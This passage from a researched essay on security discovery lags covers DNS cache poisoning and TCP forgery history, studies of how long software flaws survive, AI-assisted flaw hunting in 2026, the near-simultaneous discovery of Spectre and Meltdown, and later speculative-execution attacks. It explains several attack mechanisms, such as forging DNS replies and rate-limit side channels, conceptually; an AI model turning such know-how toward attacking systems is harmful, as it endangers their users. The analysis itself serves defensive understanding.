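4. If he wins, the resolver accepts the referral because it concerns the domain it was asking about. He now controls its answers for every name in bank.example.

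Kaminsky added queries for fresh names, which gave the attacker unlimited chances to answer before the real server, and a referral in the forged answer, which made one success enough to take over a domain.

### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose the attacker gets 100 forged replies in before the genuine one. With 65,536 possible numbers, he wins a race with a probability of 100/65,536, or about 0.15 percent. His chance of at least one win in n races is

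`1 − (1 − 100/65,536)^n`

which reaches 50 percent at about 450 races. If the cache allows one race a day, that takes about fifteen months. With Kaminsky's method and ten races a second, it takes 45 seconds. He hadn't made a single guess any likelier to succeed, but an attack that had demanded great patience now took less than a minute.

The 2008 repairs made resolvers send each query from a random port, so an attacker has to guess the port as well as the transaction number. There are up to 65,536 × 65,536 combinations, or about 4.3 billion. An attacker now needs about 30 million races for an even chance of success, which takes nearly five weeks at ten races a second. An attacker with a hundred times the bandwidth could still do that in about eight hours, but would have to send 100,000 packets a second, which a network operator has a good chance of noticing.

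Random ports were an old idea. Ptacek considered them in 1997 but rejected them because they would break existing firewall settings. Vixie wrote in 1995 that even with random numbers it was "just too easy to try them all", which is true for 16 bits but too pessimistic for 32. According to a description that Softpanorama reproduces, Daniel Bernstein's resolver dnscache already used random ports by 2001, when BIND used the same port for every query. BIND users therefore lacked a workable defence for at least seven years after a competitor adopted it.

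### Why the warnings had so little effect

This was partly because the people in charge were waiting for a better solution. In 1995, Vixie listed transaction number guessing under "What We Cannot Fix" and counted on DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures for DNS records, to solve it. He expected DNSSEC to be common in about two years at the earliest. A partial fix that broke firewalls must have looked like a poor use of time when a complete one seemed to be on the way.

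DNSSEC then took far longer than he expected, for reasons described in the Internet Society's history. Owners of names saw no reason to sign their records while resolvers didn't check signatures, and providers saw no reason to check while so few records were signed. Sweden's registry also found problems with privacy and scale when it tried DNSSEC around 2000, and the designers had to spend years more on it. The history cites an estimate that deployment in Poland, which had 1.3 million names, would cost 1.2 to 1.5 million euros. That is about one euro per name, but those who paid it would gain little until others deployed DNSSEC too.

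A visible attack changed these calculations. Two clear papers had led to little change in almost a decade before the attack on Shimomura, but TCP's main remedy came 17 months after it. In 2008, vendors agreed on random ports within months of Kaminsky's finding, although the underlying danger had been public since 1989. They were still responding to new information, because until then a vendor could reasonably have thought that poisoning a resolver that used random transaction numbers was too slow to be worth an attacker's time.

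### Later returns

An attempt to prevent TCP forgery led to its return. In 2004, Paul Watson pointed out that an attacker who only wanted to cut a connection didn't need the exact sequence number, because computers accepted a reset packet with any number in a fairly wide range. The attacker would need fewer than 131,072 attempts. TCP's designers responded with a rule that a computer should answer a suspicious packet with a challenge. Linux adopted the rule in 2012, with a limit of 100 challenges a second shared across all connections.

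In 2016, researchers at the University of California, Riverside, showed that this shared limit was a side channel. The attacker sends the server a forged packet in a client's name, then provokes challenges on his own connection and counts them. If he gets 99 instead of 100, the forged packet must have used up a challenge, so he has learned something about the client's connection. By repeating this, he could find the right sequence numbers in about a minute.

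SAD DNS, published in 2020 by researchers from Riverside and Tsinghua University, used a similar trick against random ports. A computer that receives a packet on a closed port returns an error message, and Linux also limited the total number of these messages. An attacker could find out whether a group of ports included an open one by sending forged probes to the group and then testing whether the limit had been reached. Once he knew the port, he had only the 65,536 possible transaction numbers left to guess. Searching for the two values separately reduced the 4.3 billion combinations to about 131,000 guesses.

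In October 2025, BIND's maintainers fixed a weak random number generator that could let an attacker predict both the port and the transaction number. They also fixed a flaw that caused BIND to accept unrequested records too readily, a weakness of the kind Kashpureff had exploited 28 years earlier.

DNSSEC would stop most of these DNS attacks, because a forger can't produce a valid signature. But it protects a name only if the owner has signed it and the resolver checks the signature. Operators signed the root, the top of the name system, in 2010. By 2025, about a third of internet users relied on resolvers that checked signatures, but owners had signed only around one in twenty .com names.

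### Two different lags

The table counts from 4.2BSD for TCP and from the revised design of 1987 for DNS. The DNS start date is approximate.

| Event | TCP sequence prediction (from 1983) | DNS cache poisoning (from about 1987) |
|---|---|---|
| First public hint | 2 years (1985) | 2 years (1989) |
| First public demonstration | 2 years (1985) | 8 years (1995) |
| Main remedy | 13 years (1996) | 21 years (2008) |

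A published warning protects few users by itself, so the lag from design to remedy is a better measure of how long they were exposed than the lag to the first hint. The first hint came two years after the design in both cases, but the lag to the remedy was six times as long for TCP and ten times as long for DNS.

Even the longer lag is approximate. Users stayed vulnerable for longer if their vendors or providers were slow to install the remedy, and for less time if they had protected themselves in some other way, for example by replacing password-free logins with SSH, an encrypted login program that appeared in 1995. Web users today also have further protection, because a browser that reaches a false address on an encrypted connection will normally warn them that it can't verify the site's identity.

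## How long individual software flaws survive

Unlike the case histories, studies of individual flaws cover thousands of lags without selecting the striking ones. They show how long a mistake can remain in software that many people examine, and how much that time depends on who is searching. This dependence became obvious in 2026, when AI models found flaws that had been in heavily tested programs for decades.

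### Dating a flaw's arrival

Records usually show when a flaw was fixed but not when it was introduced, because nobody noticed the mistake when they made it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected public records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks. The records list the affected versions but not the dates the flaws were introduced, and fewer than a tenth of the flaws had a discovery date. Nearly all of those dates came from Red Hat and marked the day Red Hat heard about the flaw.

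Alexopoulos and colleagues instead worked backwards from each fix to estimate when the flaw was introduced. Open-source projects keep a dated record of every change to their code, and a command called `git blame` shows which change last touched a given line. They ran it on the lines that a fix removed and on the lines next to those it added, since the mistake was probably there or close by. These lines often led to several changes, so the researchers averaged the dates, weighting each change by how often it came up. If three lines date from January 2010 and one from January 2014, the estimate is January 2011.

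Researchers tested the method on 1,171 flaws whose origins people had already traced by hand. It overestimated the average lifetime, which was actually 1,248 days, by 117 days. The errors for individual flaws were far larger, with a standard deviation of more than 900 days, but they mostly cancel out in a big enough group. For 100 flaws, the margin of error is about 176 days either way. The method can therefore be used to compare whole projects, but it is nearly useless for dating an individual flaw.

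### Four years on average

The sample consisted of 5,914 flaws from 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, and Alexopoulos and colleagues could assign a lifetime to 5,436 of them. The average time from introduction to fix was 1,501 days (just over four years), and the median was just under three years. Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, had the shortest average, about two years. The average was nearly five years in Linux, seven in OpenSSL and almost nine in tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic.

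A tenth of the flaws lasted about six months or less, and another tenth lasted more than nine and a half years. The lifetimes are roughly exponentially distributed, so a flaw's chance of being fixed in the next month hardly depends on its age.

The type of flaw made little difference either. Alexopoulos and colleagues sorted the flaws into six broad types, such as memory errors and failures to check input. Average lifetimes ranged from 3.7 to 4.8 years across the whole sample. These differences were statistically significant, but those within Linux, Chromium or Firefox alone were not. The types differ in the full sample because some are more common in projects where all flaws live longer. Lapses in coding practice, such as infinite loops, had the longest average lifetime in the full sample and the shortest in Firefox. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that the flaws in a project are about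 equally hard to find, at least after release, and that people find them in random order.

A short average flaw lifetime doesn't mean that a program is well written. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, compared 1,630 flaws in Firefox with 263 in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Firefox had almost ten times as many flaws for its size, but they survived for less time on average. The researchers suggest that this is because Firefox has many more developers, publishes test versions and has a mature system for tracking bugs.

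All these averages are probably too low, because nobody can measure the lifetime of an undiscovered flaw. Statisticians call this bias right truncation. It is worst for young software, since a ten-year-old program can't yet contain a twenty-year-old flaw. In the sample from Alexopoulos and colleagues, lifetimes closely followed the age of each project's code, and the average for newly fixed flaws rose by about 43 days a year.

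Open-source projects began to use modern fuzzers widely in about 2016. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. In Linux, Alexopoulos and colleagues saw neither a jump nor a fall in the average lifetime of memory errors, the fuzzers' usual targets. They had expected a jump while the fuzzers cleared out old flaws, followed by a fall. One reason may be that developers fix many of the flaws fuzzers find without giving them a CVE number, so the sample leaves them out. Another may be that each round of fuzzing missed some flaws. Fuzzing of Linux's USB code turned up a batch of flaws in 2017 and another in 2019, and a different fuzzer then found more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively. Two of the longest-lived flaws in the hand-traced set were in this code and survived for more than 13 years.

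### The quiet after a release

Software engineers expect bug reports to arrive fastest just after a release, while the obvious mistakes are still there. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) tested whether this also holds for security flaws. For each of 700 releases of 38 popular products, including Windows, Firefox and the Apache web server, they compared the time from release to the first publicly reported flaw that attackers could exploit with the time from that report to the second.

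The first wait was longer than the second in 431 of the releases, or 62 percent. The median first wait was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second was about 1.5. Clark and colleagues call this initial quiet period the honeymoon.

The effect is real but moderate. If flaws turned up at a constant rate, the wait for the first flaw would by chance be longer than the wait from the first to the second in about half of releases. For releases from 2004, the share was only 49 percent. Vendors that announce several flaws together would also shorten the second wait, even if nobody searched harder.

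Of the first flaws, 77 percent also affected earlier versions of the same product. Attackers had overlooked them through at least one previous release, so these flaws can't have been especially easy to find. Clark and colleagues conclude that early in a product's life, attackers' familiarity with it matters more than the quality of its code. Attackers have to learn how a new system works, and much of what they learn while finding one flaw helps them find the next. Consistent with this, the first wait was relatively longer for flaws in new code than for inherited ones, with a ratio almost twice as high.

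Clark and colleagues did not measure familiarity directly, and they suggest that the first report may also attract attackers who had been busy elsewhere. Which explanation is right matters little when judging a new product. In both, the early lack of reports is due to the people searching for flaws, and the code may be no more secure then than it is later.

Microsoft claimed a 45 percent improvement because people found 66 flaws in Windows Vista during its first year, compared with 119 in Windows XP over the same period. But XP was about six years old by then. People had found only 28 flaws in XP during its own first year. At the end of that year, XP would have looked very safe, and safer than Vista did at the same age.

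Finding few flaws in the first months after a release is thus weak evidence of safety, weaker than it would be if flaws were discovered at a constant rate. This quiet period should also last longer for a new kind of system than for a new version of an old one, because attackers have more to learn. The steadier rate of discovery in the sample from Alexopoulos and colleagues doesn't contradict this, since most of those flaws came from established projects that searchers already knew well.

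### Flaws that somebody keeps secret

Some people who find flaws tell nobody, because a flaw without a public fix is valuable to criminals, armies and intelligence agencies. Ablon and Bogart (2017) got rare access to the records of a private research group that collects such flaws. Their study for the American research institute RAND, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, covers more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, more than half of which were still unknown to the public.

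Ablon and Bogart estimated that such flaws stay secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group finds them. About a quarter become public within a year and a half, and another quarter stay secret for more than nine and a half years.

This measurement starts later than the others, when the group discovers the flaw, which may have been in the product for years by then. These flaws must therefore have lasted longer than 6.9 years on average from their introduction, though nobody knows how much longer.

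| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | The flaw enters the code | The project fixes it | Average 4.1 years, median 3.0 |
| Clark and colleagues | The vendor releases a version | The first flaw in it becomes public | Median 110 days |
| Ablon and Bogart | A private group finds the flaw | The flaw becomes public | Average 6.9 years |

The RAND average is longer than the four years from Alexopoulos and colleagues, even though it is measured from a later starting point, partly because it takes account of flaws that are still secret. Suppose a group holds ten flaws, of which four became public after two years each and six are still secret after eight. Averaging only the four gives two years, but the ten have already lasted 5.6 years on average, and that figure will rise while the six stay secret. Ablon explains in her slides, also titled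 *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, that the study therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

The two samples also cover different software. The private group's flaws were mostly in closed products, with Microsoft the most common vendor. A group that wants to keep using its flaws also has a reason to prefer those that others are unlikely to find. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* calls the dataset small and possibly idiosyncratic, and notes that the study measured when flaws became public, which may differ from when a rival agency found them. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted whether it would have a long or short life. Ablon thinks this was probably because they had too little data.

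Attackers can evidently also keep the flaws they find secret. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an earlier study of 18 flaws that attackers used for an average of 312 days before the public knew of them.

### What AI models found in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company started Project Glasswing, which gave the model only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to search their own and open-source software for flaws.

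In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file. Each copy read the code, guessed where it might fail, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Another copy then judged whether the report was correct and important.

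Many of the flaws it found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in code that OpenBSD added in 1998 to handle TCP acknowledgements. It let an attacker crash a machine by sending sequence numbers about two billion away from the expected range. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost less than $20,000 in total.

Another flaw had survived for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video library fuzzed so heavily that researchers have written whole papers on how to do it. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to. It marks empty entries with the number 65,535. Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so no slice gets that number. But an attacker can make a frame with 65,536 slices, and because numbering starts at zero, the last slice is number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats the empty entries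 as parts of that slice and writes outside its own memory. The numbering mistake dates from 2003 but was harmless until a developer rewrote the code in 2010, so the flaw's age depends on which year is counted as its start.

Other AI systems had similar successes. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI in programming, a system from the company AISLE found all twelve flaws that OpenSSL fixed in its January 2026 security release. Google's Big Sleep reported twenty previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including FFmpeg.

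These are selected examples, and Carlini and colleagues give no average age to compare with the earlier four years. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, provides more systematic evidence. He compared 13 firms in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using its models, over the six months before and after the launch. Relative to the Chinese firms, those with access more than doubled their disclosures, adding about 36 flaws per firm each month to an earlier average of 29.

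The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The increase was only about 40 percent relative to 26 large firms outside China, though that comparison had to stop in May, when access had just begun to show results. The extra disclosures seem to be newly discovered flaws. Flaws that the firms credited to their own staff rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm. The typical delay between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, whereas releasing an old backlog would have raised it. Mosk couldn't see when each flaw entered the code, so he used the number of affected releases as a rough sign of age. Disclosures of flaws present in many releases rose by about 80 percent, which suggests the model found many old flaws as well as recent ones.

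Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the project's first weeks. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of only 97 repairs, according to its dashboard figures, reproduced by Openwall (2026). The security company VulnCheck found that five months into the project, maintainers had received only 9.8 percent of the findings in Anthropic's ledger and had fixed 202 of them. Repair delays are worst for reports that arrive in bulk. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in this field, reports that Chrome's developers fixed flaws credited to AI in 16 to 26 days, faster than they fixed flaws from other outside reports.

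The lifetimes in the older studies therefore depended heavily on how well people could search with the fairly simple tools of the time. Those samples left out flaws that were still undiscovered after 15 or 20 years, so the true average was higher than four years. But a search of FFmpeg that cost about $10,000 found a flaw that people and fuzzers had missed for 16 years. If strong models search new code from the start, flaws like these should be found much sooner.

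The statistics may not show this for some time. When developers repair many old flaws, the average age of repaired flaws rises, even though each remaining flaw has become easier to find. Slow repairs will raise the average further, because a lifetime that ends with the fix includes any months a report waits in a queue.

### Why these are not discovery lags

The model also found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that lets a stranger take complete control of a file server. The server copies up to 400 bytes from an incoming packet into a space with room for 96. Aleph One explained this kind of stack overflow in *Phrack* in 1996, about thirteen years before the mistake entered FreeBSD, so the flaw's 17 years are not part of the discovery lag for buffer overflows.

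Most flaws in the large samples are of familiar types. Of the 207 flaws in the RAND data, 98 were heap or stack buffer overflows. Clark and colleagues attribute 92 percent of the inherited flaws to coding errors such as overflows and poor input checks. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors, partly because an automatic checker can confirm them. Mosk found that flaws that no automatic test can confirm rose about as much as the others, but his examples, such as missing permission checks and weak cryptography, were also familiar types.

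This limits what one can conclude from the similar lifetimes of different types of flaw. Once searchers know about two types, they may find examples of both equally quickly, even if one type took two years to think of and the other took twenty.

Dating flaws from code changes also works badly for attack classes that come from a design. For example, an operating system's developers can add protection against Spectre by changing their own code. Running `git blame` on the changed lines would show when somebody wrote them, not when processors began to execute instructions speculatively.

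The discovery of a new attack class can distort the measured lifetimes of individual flaws. Suppose a class becomes known in 2018, and programmers had made the underlying mistake in 1998, 2008 and 2017. Searchers may find all three flaws within weeks, with lifetimes of about 20, 10 and 1 years. Those lifetimes depend on when the class was discovered, so they don't measure how hard each flaw was to find. Alexopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a new class can cause such a burst of discoveries, but they saw no sign in their data that the lifetimes of different flaws were linked. If new classes appeared during the years they studied, the resulting flaws were probably too few to stand out among thousands of familiar ones.

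An attack class could be quicker or slower to find than a typical flaw. People can discover it through any of its examples, and a common mistake may have thousands. But the first finder also has to recognise an attack that nobody has described, and there may be no tool that flags it. Spectre took 22 years to find, even though every program on a vulnerable processor offered a chance to notice it.

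## Independent discovery at the same time

After 22 years in which nobody is known to have reported Spectre, four teams told Intel about Spectre or Meltdown between June and December 2017. This cluster would suggest that something had recently made the attacks easier to find if all the teams had worked independently, but some of them did not.

### Who knew what in 2017

Researchers were discussing the idea a year before the first report. Anders Fogh and Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology talked about it at a conference in August 2016, according to the Taipei Times. Gruss told Fogh that the chipmakers would have found such a glaring hole during testing. In November, Fogh described the idea to Gruss's colleague Michael Schwarz, who didn't believe it either. That autumn, Daniel Genkin, Yuval Yarom and Mike Hamburg had a similar idea at a conference in California, but Genkin told Knowledge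 at Wharton that none of them realized its implications.

Fogh made the connection to speculative execution around the New Year. By his own account, he got a Spectre-like attack working in March 2017 while in the audience at someone else's talk. The attack worked on code he had added to a program himself, and he didn't publish it.

Google's Jann Horn made his discovery in April. His first report to the chipmakers, on 1 June, covered Spectre but not Meltdown. Horn (2018) writes that he and his colleagues had discussed reading kernel memory directly but thought it unlikely to work. They tested it later and reported it before 28 July.

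On that day Fogh published a failed attempt at the same attack. *Negative Result* (Fogh, 2017) describes a program that tried to read a kernel address and then looked in the cache for a trace of the value, as in Meltdown. When the address held zero, the memory location that stood for zero was cached. Reading that location took about 71 cycles, against 286 in a control run, so the processor had kept executing instructions after the forbidden read. Fogh then ensured that the kernel address held 4,096, which should have moved the trace one page further along. The trace didn't move, and he concluded that Intel's chip replaces forbidden data with a zero before later instructions can use it.

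Fogh was very close. Horn saw zeros too, but apparently only when the kernel's data was not sufficiently cached. Fogh also warned that he seemed to have opened a "Pandora's box", because an attacker could observe discarded work and probably influence it. His post, which got little reaction, is therefore a good candidate for the first public hint of Spectre, five months before the full disclosure.

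Thomas Prescher of the German company Cyberus read the post and spent an evening in late November trying to make sense of it with friends in Dresden. He then went home and had working code by two in the morning.

The Graz team found the attack through its work on a defence, KAISER, which it had proposed on a Linux mailing list in May. Horn replied the next day, copying Fogh, so the researchers were in touch before anyone had told Intel anything, though Horn kept his discovery from the others. In the autumn the team noticed engineers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft working hard to get KAISER into Linux, sometimes without saying why. Amazon found that one patch made certain operations take about 400 percent longer, but still wanted every Linux user to have it. The only explanation Schwarz and his colleagues could think of was that the companies were keeping quiet about a much worse attack.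 They ran their own test on 3 December, and the attack worked.

| Finder | Found | Told Intel | Links to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horn | April 2017 | 1 June (Spectre), before 28 July (Meltdown) | Had not seen Fogh's work |
| Fogh | Partial results, March to July 2017 | Published on 28 July | Had suggested the idea to Graz |
| Kocher, Genkin, Yarom, Hamburg | Idea in 2016, developed in 2017 | December (Spectre) | None known |
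| Cyberus | Late November 2017 | About 4 December (Meltdown) | Worked from Fogh's post |
| Graz | 3 December 2017 | 4 December (Meltdown) | Fogh's suggestions, and the companies' work on KAISER |

Horn, Cyberus and Graz each found Meltdown without being given the answer, and Flashpoint's *Understanding the Meltdown and Spectre Vulnerabilities* (2018) describes them as independent discoverers. But Cyberus started from Fogh's post, and Graz partly from the industry's response to Horn's report, so the three separate lines of work were those of Horn, Fogh and Kocher's group. Lipp and colleagues also mention a paper by Maisuradze and Rossow, who had tried to read kernel memory this way and failed.

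### A blank spot on the map, or a coincidence

Fogh also uses his comparison of processor research to mapping unknown country to explain the collision. Everyone starts from the same published papers, so the edge of the known area looks much the same to all of them. His friendship with Gruss began with such collisions. In 2015 and 2016 the two kept getting the same results on Rowhammer and caches, until they stopped competing and worked together.

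Horn's list of sources supports this. He started from a 2016 paper on branch predictors by Dmitry Evtyushkin and colleagues, and took the basic idea for the second variant of Spectre from a follow-up by Felix Wilhelm. Fogh cited the same paper in his July post.

Paul Kocher disagrees. In a Wired article that Gruber (2018) quotes, he calls the timing "a crazy coincidence", says the two lines of work had nothing in common, and sees no reason why someone couldn't have found the attack years earlier. He came to the subject by studying trade-offs between speed and security after leaving a full-time job. But his co-author Yarom helped invent Flush+Reload, one of the main results on Fogh's map, so the two lines of work were less separate than Kocher suggests.

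A rough calculation also supports Fogh. If Spectre had been equally easy to find since 2005, and independent discoveries happened about once every twelve years, the chance of a second one in the seven months between Horn's first report and the disclosure would be about 5 percent. This somewhat overstates the case, because people only do such calculations after a coincidence has happened. The calculation would also be invalid if others had found Spectre before 2017 and kept quiet.

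The sociologist Robert K. Merton had made the same argument as Fogh, but about science in general. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he reported on 264 discoveries that more than one person had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, and two had nine. Merton argued that multiple independent discovery is the normal pattern. Many discoveries that seem to have a single author turn out to have forgotten predecessors, and scientists often drop their work when somebody else publishes first, so the second discovery is never recorded.

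Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, showed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) how much of this pattern chance could produce. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 184 apples have two takers and 61 have three, close to Merton's counts of 179 and 51. Another 368 apples have only one taker, and 368 have none. If discovery works anything like this, a discovery can be ripe and still go unmade for a long time, and a lone discoverer doesn't show that the field was unready. The model predicts fewer than one discovery with six or more finders, but Merton counted eleven, so some discoveries must be easier to make than others.

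On this account, Kocher can be right that Spectre had been discoverable for years, and Fogh can be right that far more people were looking for it by 2017.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Single flaws are common enough for researchers to measure how often two parties find the same one. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) searched the records of four software projects for flaws that two different parties had reported. They counted only serious flaws, except in OpenSSL, where they also counted flaws of medium severity.

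| Product | Years | Flaws | Reported by a second party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These are revised figures. The paper's first version had rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because many of Chrome's duplicates came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting twice.

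The OpenSSL rate is probably too low. Google's Neel Mehta and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, yet the project's records credit only Mehta. Someone connected with the project also told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects may publish a fix within a week. After that, hardly anyone reports the flaw again.

Ablon and Bogart got a much lower figure from the private group's collection. At the end of each year they calculated what share of the group's remaining secret flaws had become public, then removed those flaws before the next count. The median share was 5.76 percent a year. For 90-day periods it was 0.87 percent, and over the whole 14 years about 40 percent of the flaws became public.

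Much of the gap comes from what the two studies counted. Herr and colleagues asked whether any two parties had reported the same flaw to its vendor, and people hunting for rewards tend to search the same popular products. Ablon and Bogart asked whether outsiders had also found the flaws held by one skilled group, which had good reason to prefer flaws that others would miss. The reports in the first study also may not be fully independent, because when a well-known researcher finds a flaw in a program, others look there too.

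The gap may also be smaller than it looks. If the risk of exposure is constant, as Ablon and Bogart assume, their average secret life of 6.9 years means that about 13.5 percent of the flaws should become public each year. That is more than twice their own yearly rate of 5.7 percent and close to the 12.7 percent from Herr and colleagues. The 5.7 percent rate is a median, so a few years with many exposures hardly affect it, and the lifetime estimate uses only the 127 flaws with good dates. The 5.7 percent rate therefore probably understates the chance that a secret flaw will become public within a year.

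Both studies predate the AI searches of 2025 and 2026. There seems to be no comparable rate for those years yet, but it is probably higher. Two companies that point the same model at the same code should often find the same flaws, because the model has the same knowledge and gaps each time. Slow repairs would also raise the rate, since they leave more time for a second report. Two users of one model are arguably not independent, but Herr and colleagues faced the same question with fuzzers. They counted it as a rediscovery when two parties found a flaw with the same tool, because an attacker can use that tool too.

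### Estimating what nobody has found

The overlap between searchers' findings can also be used to estimate how many flaws remain. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark some fish, release them, and check how many in the next catch have marks.

Suppose that one team finds 20 flaws in a program and another finds 15, and that 5 are on both lists. The first team had already found 5 of the second team's 15, or a third. If that third is typical, the first team's 20 flaws are a third of the total:

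`20 × 15 / 5 = 60`

Together the teams have found 30 different flaws, so about 30 of an estimated 60 remain undiscovered. The estimate is unreliable when the overlap is small. With 4 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 75, and with 6 it would be 50.

A worse problem is that the method assumes the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose the program has 200 flaws, and published papers describe the kinds that 50 of them belong to. Both teams have read the papers and look only for those kinds. They should have about 6 flaws in common (20 × 15 / 50), so the formula gives an estimate of 50. That is roughly right for the kinds they looked for, but it leaves out the other 150 flaws. If the papers also lead both teams to the same easy examples, they might share 10 flaws, and the estimate falls to 30.

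The more closely searchers follow the same literature, the safer the program appears. Ablon and Bogart make the related point that even deeply buried flaws can show a high overlap if everyone uses the same techniques. The estimate can also be too high. Two teams with quite different skills might find only one flaw in common, which would give an estimate of 300.

The method is nearly useless for whole attack classes. Horn found both Spectre and Meltdown, and Kocher's group found Spectre, so the estimated total is 2 × 1 / 1 = 2. That would have meant there was nothing left to find in January 2018, when Kocher was already telling reporters to expect more flaws and more variations.

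### Recognising ripeness beforehand

Recognising in advance that an attack is ripe for discovery would require listing all the techniques it needs, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without already knowing the attack. The list is easy to write once the attack is known. If Spectre had been published in 2010, someone would surely have said that it had been ripe for discovery since the branch prediction papers of 2007.

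In 2016, Fogh and Gruss independently made one of that year's findings about forbidden memory addresses, and Fogh suspected there was much more to find.

But people who knew all this still guessed wrong. Gruss and Schwarz knew the papers as well as anybody, and between them they doubted Fogh's idea three times. Horn thought Meltdown unlikely shortly before he made it work, and even Fogh didn't expect to succeed. Nobody counts the similar hunches that led to no discovery, so nobody can say how often such signs come before a real one. Researchers could test this by writing down where they expect the next attack class and checking the list ten years later.

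Ripeness may partly explain why two parties separately reported prompt injection in 2022. For now, it is less useful for predicting when an attack will be found, since Spectre may have been ripe for twelve years before Horn found it.

### Finders who don't publish

If three lines of open research found Spectre within about a year, some intelligence agency or criminal group may well have found it too. Flashpoint made this point in January 2018 and added that such groups have no reason to share what they know. If Fogh's explanation of the coincidence is right, a secret group that relied on published papers would probably have found Spectre in 2016 or 2017, but if Kocher's is right, it could have had the attack for a decade. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence against earlier secret discovery because, according to Genkin, Spectre and Meltdown leave very few traces.

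The period after the first discovery is easier to judge. Horn's findings stayed secret for about seven months, rather than the more usual 90 days, and three other teams found Spectre or Meltdown in that time. Fixes visible on the public Linux mailing lists alerted one of them. Individual flaws can be rediscovered even faster. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of second reports of a flaw came within a month of the first, though this share is somewhat inflated because reports are mostly not counted once a fix is public.

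## Related attacks after a first disclosure

Researchers have published new attacks related to Spectre and Meltdown every year since January 2018. Many work on chips sold before then, so the first disclosure revealed only part of the danger in speculative execution.

### A count from 2018 to 2026

The number of related attacks depends heavily on the counting rule. The *Hardware vulnerabilities* section of the Linux kernel documentation had 18 pages in March 2026. The table counts pages that cover a way to leak data through work that a processor discards, by the year the attack became public. It excludes six pages that cover defences, general advice or a flaw that only crashes the machine. The last column names some attacks that don't have their own page.

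| Year | Attacks with a page | Number | Others, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Spectre, Foreshadow | 2 | Meltdown, Speculative Store Bypass |
| 2019 | Microarchitectural Data Sampling, TSX Asynchronous Abort | 2 | SWAPGS |
| 2020 | Special Register Buffer Data Sampling | 1 | Load Value Injection |
| 2021 | None | 0 | Floating Point Value Injection |
| 2022 | MMIO Stale Data | 1 | Retbleed, Branch History Injection |
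| 2023 | Cross-Thread Return Address Predictions, Inception, Downfall | 3 | Zenbleed |
| 2024 | Register File Data Sampling | 1 | GhostRace, Indirector |
| 2025 | Indirect Target Selection, VMScape | 2 | Branch Privilege Injection, Transient Scheduler Attacks |
| 2026 | None by March | 0 | TONTOU, Branch Target Reuse, SKYFALL |

Twelve attacks meet the strict rule, which excludes even Meltdown. Half of the twelve date from 2023 or later, so there is no sign of a decline.

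Vendors and researchers also disagree about what is new. In 2026, researchers reported a leak in AMD chips as a new issue, partly because it works without the unusually small numbers that a similar attack from 2021 used. AMD filed it under the 2021 attack, whose description had never required such numbers. Intel likewise describes the attack in *TONTOU* (Trujillo and Yan, 2026) as related to scenarios its guidance already covers. Trujillo and Yan object that the guidance doesn't mention interrupts, which their attack depends on.

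### The first follow-ups

Foreshadow, disclosed in August 2018, read data from enclaves, areas of memory that Intel chips protect even from the operating system. Meltdown needs the forbidden read to cause an error, but reading an enclave usually returned a dummy value instead. In Foreshadow, the attacker marks the enclave's memory as absent, so reading it causes an error. The processor stops the read, but it may already have sent the address to its nearest cache, and the instructions that follow can use any data the cache holds for that address. A second version let a rented virtual machine read everything in that cache, including other customers' data.

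Microarchitectural Data Sampling followed in 2019, and the fixes for Foreshadow did not stop it. It takes data from small buffers inside the processor that hold values on their way to or from memory. The attacker can't choose which address to read, which Meltdown allows, but sees fragments of what other programs have recently read or written.

### A systematic search for gaps

Most of these discoveries came from researchers following up individual ideas. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) instead classified the known attacks and tested the combinations nobody had tried.

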